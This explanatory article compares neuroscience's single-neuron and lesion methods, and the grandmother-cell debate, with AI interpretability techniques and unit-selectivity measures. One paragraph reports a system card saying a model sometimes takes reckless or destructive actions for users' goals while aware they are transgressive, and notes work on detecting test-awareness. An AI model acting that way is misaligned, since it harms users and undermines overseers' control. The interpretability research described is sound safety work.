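# What neuroscience's debates about single neurons and lesions imply for AI interpretability

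## What are single-unit recordings and lesions, and what are their counterparts in AI?

A single-unit recording measures the electrical activity of one nerve cell in a living brain. A lesion is lasting damage to part of a brain, caused by illness, injury or a deliberate experiment on an animal. Neuroscientists have long used both to find out what the parts of a brain do, and have argued for decades about how much these methods can establish.

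Researchers in AI interpretability try to explain an artificial neural network's outputs by examining its internal workings, and they now use close equivalents of these neuroscience methods. They record the output of single elements of a network, disable chosen parts of it, and read information from patterns across many elements. The neuroscientists' arguments may therefore apply to AI as well, although some depend on facts about brains that have no parallel in software.

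### Neurons, spikes and firing rates

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals from other cells and sends out signals of its own. In *Neuronal Dynamics*, Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues divide a typical neuron into dendrites that collect incoming signals, a cell body that combines them, and an axon, a long fibre that carries the output to other neurons. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. In the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, one neuron often connects to more than 10,000 others.

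A signal that arrives at an excitatory synapse raises the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane by about one millivolt, and a signal at an inhibitory synapse lowers it. If the voltage climbs 20 to 30 millivolts above its resting level, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels along the axon without changing shape. Triggering a spike takes roughly 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short time. Because all the spikes of a given neuron look alike, only their number and timing carry information.

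Researchers usually summarize this activity by the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A neuron rarely fires the same way twice in response to the same stimulus, so experimenters repeat the stimulus and average. If the neuron fires Nᵢ spikes on trial i and each trial lasts T seconds, the rate is the average of the Nᵢ divided by T (Fee, 2018, *Spike trains*). A neuron that fires 8, 12 and 10 spikes on three half-second trials has a rate of 10 / 0.5 = 20 spikes per second. Fee points out that counting over a different timescale gives a different rate.

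### Isolating one cell and plotting its tuning curve

To record spikes in a living animal, an experimenter pushes a fine metal electrode into the brain until its tip lies in the space between cells, where it usually picks up spikes from several neurons at once. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes how researchers separate them. A filter keeps the fast part of the signal, typically between 300 and 3,000 hertz. Software then marks each time the voltage crosses a threshold, commonly three to five times the estimated noise, and groups the marked spikes by shape. This works because a spike's shape at the electrode depends on the form of the neuron and on its distance and angle from the tip.

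Neuroscientists call a cell that they have separated in this way a "single unit", and a mixture that they cannot separate "multiunit" activity. They can check the separation by looking at spike timing, because a neuron needs a short recovery time after each spike. A group with spikes less than about 2.5 milliseconds apart probably contains more than one cell. The sorting matters most where neighbouring neurons respond to different things. Rey and his co-authors note that adjacent neurons in the human hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fire to unrelated concepts, and that a neuron that seldom fires is easy to miss among more active ones.

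The classic example of single-unit recording is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this line of research, the neurons did not fire when they showed the cats round spots. In 1958, after several hours on a single cell, they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their apparatus when the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the moving edge of the glass rather than to the dot.

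In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported on 303 cells. They projected patterns of light onto a screen in front of anaesthetised cats and mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina or visual scene in which light could change its firing. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, separated by straight boundaries. Light on an excitatory region raised the cell's firing, light on an inhibitory region suppressed it, and light on both together had little or no effect. Many of these receptive fields had a long, narrow centre, and the best stationary stimulus for them was a slit of light that just covered it. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly reduced or abolished the response. The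 preferred angle differed from cell to cell.

A tuning curve graphs this kind of result. The experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, here the angle of the bar, presents each value several times, and plots the neuron's average firing rate against that property. For a simple cell, the curve peaks at the preferred angle and falls on both sides. Fee's other examples are auditory neurons that fire most for certain sound frequencies and motor cortex neurons that fire most for certain directions of arm movement. A neuron's selectivity is how much more it responds to one class of input than to others.

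### Lesions and stimulation

A recording shows when a neuron fires, but not whether any of the animal's behavior depends on that firing. To find out, researchers interfere with the brain. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods common to neuroscience and AI interpretability, begins with the simplest case, in which part of the system permanently stops working. In people this happens through naturally occurring brain damage, while in animals experimenters make the lesion.

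Other methods are reversible. Transcranial magnetic stimulation disturbs a region of the human brain with magnetic pulses through the skull. Optogenetics uses light to switch neurons on or off once they have been genetically modified to respond to it. Experimenters have used it in rodents to turn individual neurons on and off and to locate the cells behind specific memories, typically of a setting the animal had learned to fear.

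### A small artificial network

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetical calculation whose design borrows loosely from the brain. Its basic element is a unit, which AI papers often call a "neuron" as well. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a fixed number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function leaves positive totals alone and turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate:

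activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a unit's inputs are the nine pixels of a 3 × 3 image, each 1 if lit and 0 if dark. Its weights are 2 for the three pixels in the middle column and −1 for the other six, and its bias is −1. A vertical bar down the middle produces 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. If the lowest pixel of the bar moves one place right, the total is 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. A diagonal or horizontal bar through the centre gives −1 + 2 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the activation is 0, and a fully lit image also gives 0. The unit's tuning curve peaks at vertical, and like a simple cell, the unit hardly responds to light spread over the whole field.

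Units that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer. A second unit in this layer, with the same weights rotated 90 degrees, responds most strongly to horizontal bars. A unit in a second layer can take the activations of these two units as its inputs, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −5.

| Image | "Vertical" unit | "Horizontal" unit | Second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 5 | 0 | 0 |
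| Horizontal bar | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Plus sign | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fully lit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plus sign activates the second-layer unit among these four images. In a real network, the weights come from training rather than being picked by hand. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on examples. Large models have billions of weights.

### Directions

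The two first-layer activations are (5, 0) for the vertical bar, (0, 5) for the horizontal bar and (3, 3) for the plus sign. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, treated as one quantity. With weights of 1 and −1, the combination is 5 for the vertical bar, −5 for the horizontal bar and 0 for the plus sign. It measures how much more vertical than horizontal the image is, which neither unit measures alone.

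The name comes from geometry. If we plot each unit's activation on its own axis, every image becomes a point, and the weights (1, −1) define an arrow from the origin. The combination measures how far along the arrow the point lies. (Researchers usually scale the arrow to length 1, which here would turn 5 into about 3.5.) A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

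AI researchers can also push activations along a direction, which they call steering. Adding (1, 1) to the pair for the vertical bar changes (5, 0) into (6, 1), and the second-layer unit then outputs 6 + 1 − 5 = 2, although the image contains no plus sign. Researchers call a property of the input that a network represents a feature, and they usually take a feature to be a direction. A layer can represent more features than it has units if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

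### Units, heads and the residual stream in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

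Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. This lets an earlier word affect the prediction that follows a later one. An MLP layer works on each token separately and contains units much like those in the example above, typically four times as many as the stream has entries.

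An MLP unit adds its activation times one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the stream had only two entries and the unit's fixed vector were (0.5, −1), an activation of 3 would add (1.5, −3). A researcher can therefore ask which inputs activate the unit and what it adds to the stream when they do.

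No single entry of the stream has a special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, together with every set of weights that connects to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers who study the stream therefore look for directions in it. The units in an MLP layer are different because each applies its own cut-off to its own total, which a rotation would disturb.

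### The operations that match

Most methods neuroscientists use on brains now have counterparts in AI research, and He and colleagues describe many of these pairs. Recording is far easier in an artificial network, where software can store the exact activation of every unit.

| Operation | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | An electrode picks up the spikes of one neuron | Software stores the activations of units |
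| Finding the preferred input | Tuning curve | Tuning curve, or a list of the inputs that activate a unit most |
| Disabling a part | Lesion, or temporary inactivation | Ablation: replacing activations with zero, an average or another value |
| Driving a part | Stimulation with current, magnetic pulses or light | Steering: adding a vector to the activations |
| Swapping in activity from another input | Rarely feasible | Activation patching |
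| Reading a variable from many elements | Decoder | Probe |

A decoder (last row) is a statistical model, often a simple classifier, that a researcher trains to predict some variable from recorded activity, such as an animal's location from the firing of a hundred neurons. A probe is the same tool applied to activations. In the small network above, a probe for orientation could compute the (1, −1) combination and output "vertical" whenever the result is positive.

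### Three inferences

Researchers need a further step to get from any of these operations to an explanation of a brain or a network. Researchers in both fields repeatedly take three such steps.

One kind of inference takes a neuron's responses as evidence of what it represents. If a neuron fires to vertical bars, for example, the researcher concludes that it represents vertical edges. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* points out that this interpretation covers stimuli that were never shown, while the experiment only yields responses to the stimuli the researcher chose. AI researchers have used the same kind of inference to describe units for curves at particular angles, for positive or negative sentiment, and for toxic language. In current work, Shone and Dunlap choose units partly by reading the passages that activate them most and then use those units to detect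 harmful text, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also studies single units directly.

Researchers infer what a damaged part does from what the person, animal or model can no longer do. Some people with brain damage lose much of their language but can still reason, calculate and find their way around, so neuroscientists conclude that the damaged regions serve language in particular. Similarly, an AI researcher who ablates a few attention heads and sees the model fail at multiple-choice questions may conclude that those heads help answer them.

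When a decoder or probe can recover information from a brain or a model, it is easy to infer that the brain or model uses that information. Neuroscientists have decoded spatial information from activity in the human hippocampus, and AI researchers have trained probes that recover the grammatical structure of a sentence from a language model's activations. Readers might conclude that the brain uses that spatial information to navigate, or that the model relies on that grammar when it predicts the next word.

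AI researchers make these inferences because training, rather than a programmer, produces the mechanisms inside a model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hope that understanding those mechanisms will let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, control them better and predict what they will do in new situations. Safety audits already draw on such work. In its system card (a published safety assessment) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic describes attempts to measure whether the model registers that it is being tested when it does not say so. In the card for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions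 are transgressive" while it takes them.

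## Does the brain have cells that stand for a single concept?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one concept, such as a particular person's grandmother, and to no other. If the brain contained such cells, a researcher could learn what each one represents just by finding what makes it fire. Most neuroscientists have long doubted that such cells exist. Since 2005, however, recordings from human patients have revealed neurons that nearly fit this definition, though researchers disagree about how closely they fit it.

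### From pontifical cells to a college of cardinals

In 1890 the psychologist William James speculated that consciousness might belong to a single "pontifical" brain cell that all the others act on. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940. He argued instead for a "million-fold democracy" of neurons, which would now be called a population code, in which many cells carry the information jointly and no single cell identifies what the person sees.

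Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, took the opposite view in *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967). Hubel and Wiesel had recently proposed that the visual system is a hierarchy in which each stage combines the outputs of the one before to detect more complex patterns. People notice faces, animals and small objects rather than the lines and corners that Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to, so Konorski inferred that the highest areas of this hierarchy contain neurons that each respond to one such whole. He called them gnostic units, from the Greek word for knowledge. He also cited as evidence the agnosias, in which a person can see but not recognise a certain class of things. He attributed them to damage to the areas that contain the corresponding units.

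Konorski predicted neurons for faces and limbs, and within a few years Charles Gross and colleagues found them in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. But a typical face cell responded to several different faces, and its firing changed a great deal when the same face turned. A researcher had to look at several cells together to work out which face the monkey was seeing.

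The name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969 (Barwich, 2019, *The Value of Failure in Science*). In it, a fictional Russian neurosurgeon treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* by removing the several thousand brain cells that encode his mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmothers. Konorski also expected more than one gnostic unit for each percept, so neither he nor Lettvin held the view that critics later found easiest to attack, that a concept depends on one irreplaceable neuron.

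Horace Barlow took a middle position in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which set out what he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He suggested a college of cardinals in place of one pontiff. Relatively few neurons are active at any moment at the upper levels of the hierarchy, he wrote, and "each of these says a lot when it is active" (quoted in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006). He speculated that higher sensory areas are organized to represent the input as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Neuroscientists now call this kind of representation a sparse code. Barlow's claim is about how many cells fire and how informative each one is, and it does not require any cell to have only one meaning.

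### Three theses under one name

People arguing about grandmother cells often conflate three different claims. The table compares them with a dense population code, the kind Sherrington had in mind.

| Thesis | Cells for each concept | Concepts for each cell |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per concept | One | One |
| Grandmother cells | Many | One |
| Concept cells | Many | A few, usually related |
| Dense population code | A large share of all cells | A large share of all concepts |

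Each concept must activate a great many cells, because recordings would almost never find a concept's cell if it had only one. The human medial temporal lobes, deep in the sides of the brain, include the hippocampus and the amygdala and contain roughly a billion neurons. A typical recording session in the data that Waydo and colleagues analysed covered 42 units and 88 pictures. If only one neuron in the region responded to each picture, the chance of recording even one of those neurons in a session would be about 42 × 88 / 1,000,000,000, or four in a million. Yet every session contained at least three units that responded to some picture.

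Telling grandmother cells from concept cells is harder. In an experiment, both would fire for one person and stay quiet for nearly everything else. They differ only in how they would respond to things the experimenter did not show.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. The patients then spend a week or two in hospital, and many agree to look at pictures while researchers record from single neurons. Surgeons choose where to put the electrodes based on medical need, often in the medial temporal lobe.

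In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported recordings of this kind from eight patients. In a first session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a second session, they showed many different pictures of the people and things that had made some neuron fire. Collins and Jin reanalysed the results in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, and count 343 single units and 650 multiunits. Of these 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture in the first session, and 51 of those responded to only one.

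Researchers found a neuron in one patient's hippocampus that fired to all seven different pictures they showed of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of the 80 other pictures, several of which showed other celebrities. A neuron in another patient fired to various pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to her written name. A name shares no colours or shapes with a face, so this neuron's response cannot have depended on a visual detail common to the photographs.

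The next day, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. In later recordings, a neuron that fired to the *Star Wars* character Luke Skywalker, and to his written and spoken name, also fired to Yoda. Another responded to four researchers who had been working with the patient. A defender of the grandmother-cell thesis could say that these cells stand for broader concepts, such as "the blonde women in *Friends*", "Jedi" and "the people who run the experiments", but almost no result could refute the thesis if any set of related things can count as one concept.

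The early experiments showed each picture only about six times, too few to tell whether a cell responded equally to different pictures of one person. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented three pictures of each person or thing, along with its written and spoken names, 30 times each. Of 450 units in six patients, 35 responded, and these tended to fire either at full strength or not at all. For 28 of the 35, the picture the patient was looking at could not be decoded from the spike count. Responses to names more often differed in strength or timing.

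Seven of the 35 units responded to more than one identity, including one that fired in response to three television celebrities. This is probably an undercount, because each session tested only three to five identities. Rey and colleagues combined their results with earlier ones to estimate that two pictures of Bill Clinton would activate sets of cells that overlap by about 80%. The overlap would be about 40% between his picture and his written name, about 4% between him and Hillary Clinton, and below 1% between two people with no connection, such as Clinton and the footballer Lionel Messi. On this account, the set of cells that fires identifies a person, and the small overlaps link people whom the patient associates with each other.

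### What a hundred pictures can establish

Suppose a person knows 10,000 concepts and a certain neuron responds to 50 of them, or 0.5%. An experimenter shows the person 100 pictures of different things, chosen at random. The probability that the neuron responds to none of them is 0.61, to exactly one is 0.30, and to two or more is 0.09. Among neurons like this that respond at all, about 77% would therefore respond to only one picture and look like grandmother cells, even though each responds to 50 concepts.

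Showing more pictures would help, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. To be 95% confident that a cell responds to fewer than one in 10,000 other concepts, a researcher would have to show pictures of about 30,000 other concepts without getting a response. The first sessions that Rey and colleagues describe took about half an hour for 100 pictures, each shown six times. At that pace, 30,000 pictures would take 150 hours.

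Waydo and colleagues therefore turned to statistics. They defined the sparseness *a* of a neuron as the fraction of all stimuli to which it responds. If a person can recognise U things, a grandmother cell has *a* = 1/U, while a neuron in a fully distributed code has *a* = 1/2. They treated each response as all or nothing and the responses to different pictures as independent. The probability that a neuron with sparseness *a* responds to k out of n pictures is then binomial:

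P(k | a) = C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of n. To reason back from the responses to *a*, they used Bayes' rule with a flat prior, which treats every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the experiment. The result is a probability density for *a*:

f(a | k) = (n + 1) C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The mean of this density is (k + 1) / (n + 2). For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the density peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 2%. If that neuron were a grandmother cell for one of 10,000 concepts, its true sparseness would be 0.01%, and the mean estimated from that neuron alone would be about 200 times too high.

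Pooling many neurons narrows the range. If a patient views 100 pictures while forty cells are recorded, and most of the cells never respond, their shared sparseness is probably far lower than the curve for any one of them would suggest. Waydo and colleagues extended the method to whole sessions, using the number of units that responded to at least one picture and the number of pictures that activated at least one unit, and assuming all the units had the same sparseness. Their data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They counted a response when firing rose at least five standard deviations above its level before the picture appeared.

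Averaged over the sessions, the probability distribution for the sparseness, *a*, had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%. With a looser response threshold of three standard deviations, the mean was 1.2%. If the region has a billion neurons, a sparseness of 0.54% means that a typical picture activates about 5 million of them. It also means that each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 things a person recognises. The researchers concluded that the code is very sparse but does not consist of grandmother cells.

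Several biases affect this estimate, some raising it and others lowering it. Most neurons near an electrode stay silent for the whole session. In one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 cells lie within range of a tetrode (a bundle of four fine wires), yet researchers usually identify only one to five units per electrode. If the silent cells would respond only to stimuli that nobody showed, the true average sparseness is much lower than 0.54%. The choice of pictures also inflates the figure, because patients saw celebrities, landmarks and relatives, and familiar things tend to activate more cells than unfamiliar ones.

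On the other hand, some of the recorded cells may not be involved in recognising objects, and including them would make the estimate too low. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose to 0.9%. They judged this downward bias to be small and treated their result as an upper bound. They also considered that the cells might signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case, a neuron might respond to only one or a few of several hundred things the memory system is tracking at the time.

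### One population of cells or two?

The assumption that all the cells share one sparseness matters a great deal. With a sparseness of 0.54%, the model of Waydo and colleagues predicts that in an average session about 16 units will respond to about 18 pictures. The real averages were 8 units and 16 pictures, so fewer cells responded than predicted, and each responded to more pictures.

Collins and Jin explain the mismatch by proposing two groups of neurons whose response rates differ so much that a single average describes neither. In the 2005 data, 81 units responded to two or more pictures, 4.1 on average. Cells like these should respond to about 4% of all stimuli, and only about 8 of them should respond to exactly one picture, but 51 units did. The excess suggests a second, much larger group of cells that hardly ever respond. In their fit, this group makes up about 95% of the neurons,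 and each member responds to about one stimulus in 4,200.

They then account for the silent neurons near the electrodes, which they estimate at about 30 times the number detected. This raises the number of categories the sparse cells could distinguish to about 100,000, enough for one category per cell. This assumes that the silent neurons belong to the sparse group and would respond to the right picture. Nobody knows why they are silent, so the calculation allows for grandmother cells but isn't direct evidence of them.

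Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, repeated the test on a later data set that gave the full distribution of responses. Of 1,194 units in the hippocampus, 1,019 responded to none of the roughly 97 pictures, 113 to one, 30 to two and 17 to three. A model in which every unit responds to the same fraction of stimuli fitted badly. Its chi-squared, a measure of misfit, was about 510, where a good fit would give about 4. A model with two populations reduced this to 2.3, where about 2 would be expected. In that fit, over 90% of the cells belonged to a group that responds to 0.1% of stimuli, and the rest responded to about 2.6%. The two-population model also fitted the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input, but it fitted the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly.

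The case for two populations in the hippocampus is therefore strong, but the case for grandmother cells is weaker, because a cell that responds to 0.1% of 10,000 to 30,000 things still responds to 10 to 30 of them. Allowing for silent neurons or for the familiarity of the pictures would lower that number by an unknown amount.

### Would grandmother cells waste neurons?

A common theoretical objection to grandmother cells is that they are inefficient. If each neuron stands for one thing, N neurons can represent only N things, whereas patterns of activity across N on-or-off neurons can represent 2ᴺ things, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

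Collins and Jin accept this argument for the brain's representation of its current input, which must include faces and scenes the person has never seen. They reject it for memory, where the number of synapses sets the limit. If a person remembers 5,000 people, with 10,000 bits for the face, name and other details of each, the memories total 50 million bits. Collins and Jin estimate that a synapse stores roughly one bit, so the memories need about 50 million synapses. A neuron has about 10,000 synapses, so the brain needs about 5,000 neurons to store the memories, however it encodes them. Giving each remembered person their own neuron therefore requires no extra neurons.

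They illustrate the point with a memory model that Baum, Moody and Wilczek published in 1988. A thousand input neurons represent what the person perceives, and 50 of them are active at a time. To store a memory, the model takes an unused cell and strengthens its connections from the 50 inputs then active. An unrelated pattern shares only 2.5 active inputs with the stored one on average, while a cue with a quarter of the original features shares 12.5. If the cell's firing threshold is between these two values, it fires in response to the partial cue but not to unrelated patterns. Its output connections then reactivate the whole memory.

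With 500 such memory cells, this model uses as many synapses as a fully distributed network of 1,000 neurons that John Hopfield described in 2006. It stores 500 memories, whereas Hopfield's network begins to make noticeable errors at about 250. The comparison also weakens the claim that only distributed codes can complete a memory from a fragment. Another common objection, that a concept would vanish if its neuron died, applies only if each concept has a single cell. But the model depends on a distributed code for its input, so even if grandmother cells exist, they cannot be the brain's whole code.

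### The dispute over localist coding

Psychologists have a similar argument about models of the mind. In a localist model, each word or object has its own unit. In parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, the network learns to represent each one as a pattern across many units. Supporters of PDP often presented their models as more biologically realistic, but Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009) that single-cell recordings fit localist models better.

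Bowers thought neuroscientists had rejected grandmother cells because they misunderstood how localist models behave. In a localist model of reading, the unit for "dog" becomes partly active when the input is "dot", because the two words share letters, but it still stands for "dog". By the same reasoning, a neuron could stand for Jennifer Aniston and also respond somewhat to Lisa Kudrow.

David Plaut and James McClelland, two leading PDP theorists, replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that Bowers viewed distributed codes too narrowly, because such codes can include highly selective units. They also argued that localist theorists struggle to specify what a unit means. If a unit stands for whatever activates it most, every unit in a distributed network stands for something too, since each responds most strongly to some input.

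Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who both worked on the 2005 recordings, also disagreed with Bowers. In *Measuring Sparseness in the Brain* (2010), they argued that distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes lie on a continuum and that real data do not fit neatly into these categories. They recommended measuring how sparse a code is instead of choosing a label for it. They added that different brain areas may use different codes, distributed in the early sensory areas and sparser in the higher ones. Bowers answered both papers the same year. He defined a grandmother cell as the biological equivalent of a localist unit, and maintained that such cells remain plausible and that the recordings are hard to reconcile with the dense codes that many PDP models learn.

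Much of this disagreement is about definitions, but part of it can be tested. If a neuron stands for Aniston and fires to Kudrow only by association, it should fire more strongly to Aniston. Rey and colleagues report a comparison from an earlier experiment on 37 units that responded to more than one picture. The strength of the response differed significantly in only 14% of 208 pairs of pictures that showed different but associated things. This result fits a concept cell that stands for several related concepts better than it fits a localist unit that stands for one concept and responds weakly to others. It leaves open whether cells that responded to only one picture stand for a single concept.

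Barwich regards the grandmother cell as a failed idea, mainly because nobody made clear what it referred to. Researchers did not agree on whether the cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers in general, or whether it should respond to a voice or a smell as well as a face. Roy (2020), in a commentary on Barwich's *The Value of Failure in Science*, objects that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing. He argues that concept cells cannot belong to a population code, because their activity has a meaning of its own and the activity of a single neuron in a population code, by definition, does not.

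That conclusion depends on treating meaning as all or nothing. If a neuron responds to 50 out of 10,000 things, its firing narrows what a person is seeing to those 50, and other neurons can identify which one it is. Such a neuron is highly informative but still part of a population code, which is close to what Barlow proposed in 1972.

### Recent recordings

Researchers have more recently studied what the things that activate a cell have in common. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, showed patients 500 photographs from 50 object categories. They first recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, which supplies visual information to the medial temporal lobe. Activity there varied gradually along dimensions such as natural to artificial and animate to inanimate. They used these dimensions to build a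 two-dimensional map in which similar objects lie close together.

They then examined 928 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of 20 patients. For 106 of them, or 11%, the pictures that produced strong firing clustered in one region of the map. A typical region contained 20 to 30 pictures from 10 to 15 categories, often only some of the pictures in each category. These neurons seem to respond to a range of similar-looking and related objects rather than to a named concept. The photographs showed everyday objects instead of people the patients knew, and nearly nine in ten neurons did not fit the pattern, so the result does not contradict the Jennifer Aniston cell. But it suggests how sparse responses could arise without a cell for each concept, because a neuron that covers a small region of the map will not respond strongly to most pictures.

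Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, got around the shortage of stimuli in monkey research by using "digital twins", artificial networks trained to predict how individual neurons respond to images. They had twins for 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. A twin can process far more images than any animal could look at, and the researchers ran 1.2 million through each. They then gave a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, detailed captions of the 15 images that activated a neuron most, and it generated a short description of what those images shared. For neurons with enough background activity, they did the same with the 15 images that suppressed them most. AI researchers already use a similar approach to label units in artificial networks.

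To check a description, the researchers had an image generator make new pictures from it, adjusted their position, size and angle, and fed them to the twin. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best new picture produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images. Random pictures with the same adjustments did so for 8.8%. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested but only 56.6% of those in V1, perhaps because precise angles and fine patterns are hard to put into words.

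These descriptions concern visual features, such as edges in V1 and round, glossy, eye-like shapes in V4, so they are not evidence of cells for people or concepts. Lad and colleagues tested the descriptions only on the digital twins, not in the animals, and kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, which in V4 was 52% of those recorded. The test is also a weak check on whether a neuron responds only to what its description names. The top 5% of 1.2 million images is 60,000 images, while each description is based on 15, so a neuron that responded almost as strongly to some unrelated kind of image could still pass.

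## Do artificial networks have units that stand for a single concept?

Researchers can't show a patient enough pictures to establish what a neuron does not respond to, but they can run a million images through an artificial network. Even so, some have reported grandmother cells in these networks, others "object detectors", and others no highly selective units. They studied different networks, but much of the disagreement comes from how they measured selectivity.

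### Measures of selectivity

The strictest measure is localist selectivity, a test that a grandmother cell would pass. A unit is localist for a class of images, such as lamps, if every lamp image activates it more than any non-lamp image does.

To measure a unit's precision, researchers take the images that activate it most, usually the top 60, and calculate the share that belong to one class. Zhou and colleagues used this measure in 2015 and called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 75%.

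Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) compares two averages, the unit's mean activation for images in the class and its mean activation for all other images:

CCMAS = (mean in class − mean outside) / (mean in class + mean outside)

If activations are never negative, CCMAS is 0 when the two means are equal and 1 when only the class activates the unit.

When a unit is used as a detector for a class, its hit rate is the share of images in the class that push its activation past a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of other images that do the same.

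Suppose a researcher has a million images, of which 1,000 show lamps. A unit has an activation of 10 on 200 of the lamp images and on 1% of the 999,000 other images, and an activation of 0 on the rest. Its mean activation is 2 for lamp images and 0.1 for the others.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | No |
| CCMAS | (2 − 0.1) / (2 + 0.1) = 0.90 |
| Hit rate | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
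| False-alarm rate | 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% |
| Share of activating images that show lamps | 200 / 10,190 = 2% |

One unit has a CCMAS of 0.90 for lamps, but it fails to activate for four in five lamp images, and 98% of the images that do activate it show something else. Its CCMAS is still high because the measure compares average activations and doesn't account for how rare lamps are.

Precision can also mislead. In this example, 10,190 images tie for the highest activation, so a random 60 of them would include about one lamp. If 60 of the lamp images activated the unit to 11 instead of 10, they would fill the top 60 and precision would rise to 100%. The hit rate would still be 20%, and CCMAS would rise only to 0.91.

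### Butterfly units in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues compared these measures on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They recorded how 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers responded to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly (hidden layers are those between input and output). None of the units was localist for any category. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 recorded units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

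One unit had a precision of 0.98, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. By Zhou's criterion it was a monarch detector. But those 59 were 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the data set, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activated a unit more than every image outside the class. The highest share in the network was 8%, for another unit that responded most strongly to monarchs.

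They then chose, for each unit, the class and threshold that gave the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate. The highest difference was 0.91, again for monarchs, so that unit's hit rate must have been at least 91% and its false-alarm rate at most 9%. More than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else, but this is weaker evidence against a monarch detector than it seems, because only one photograph in 581 was of a monarch. If a unit fired for every monarch and for just 1% of other photographs, about 85% of the photographs it fired for would still show something else. The 8% figure is better evidence against monarch detectors, because it shows how far the activations for monarchs and for other images overlapped.

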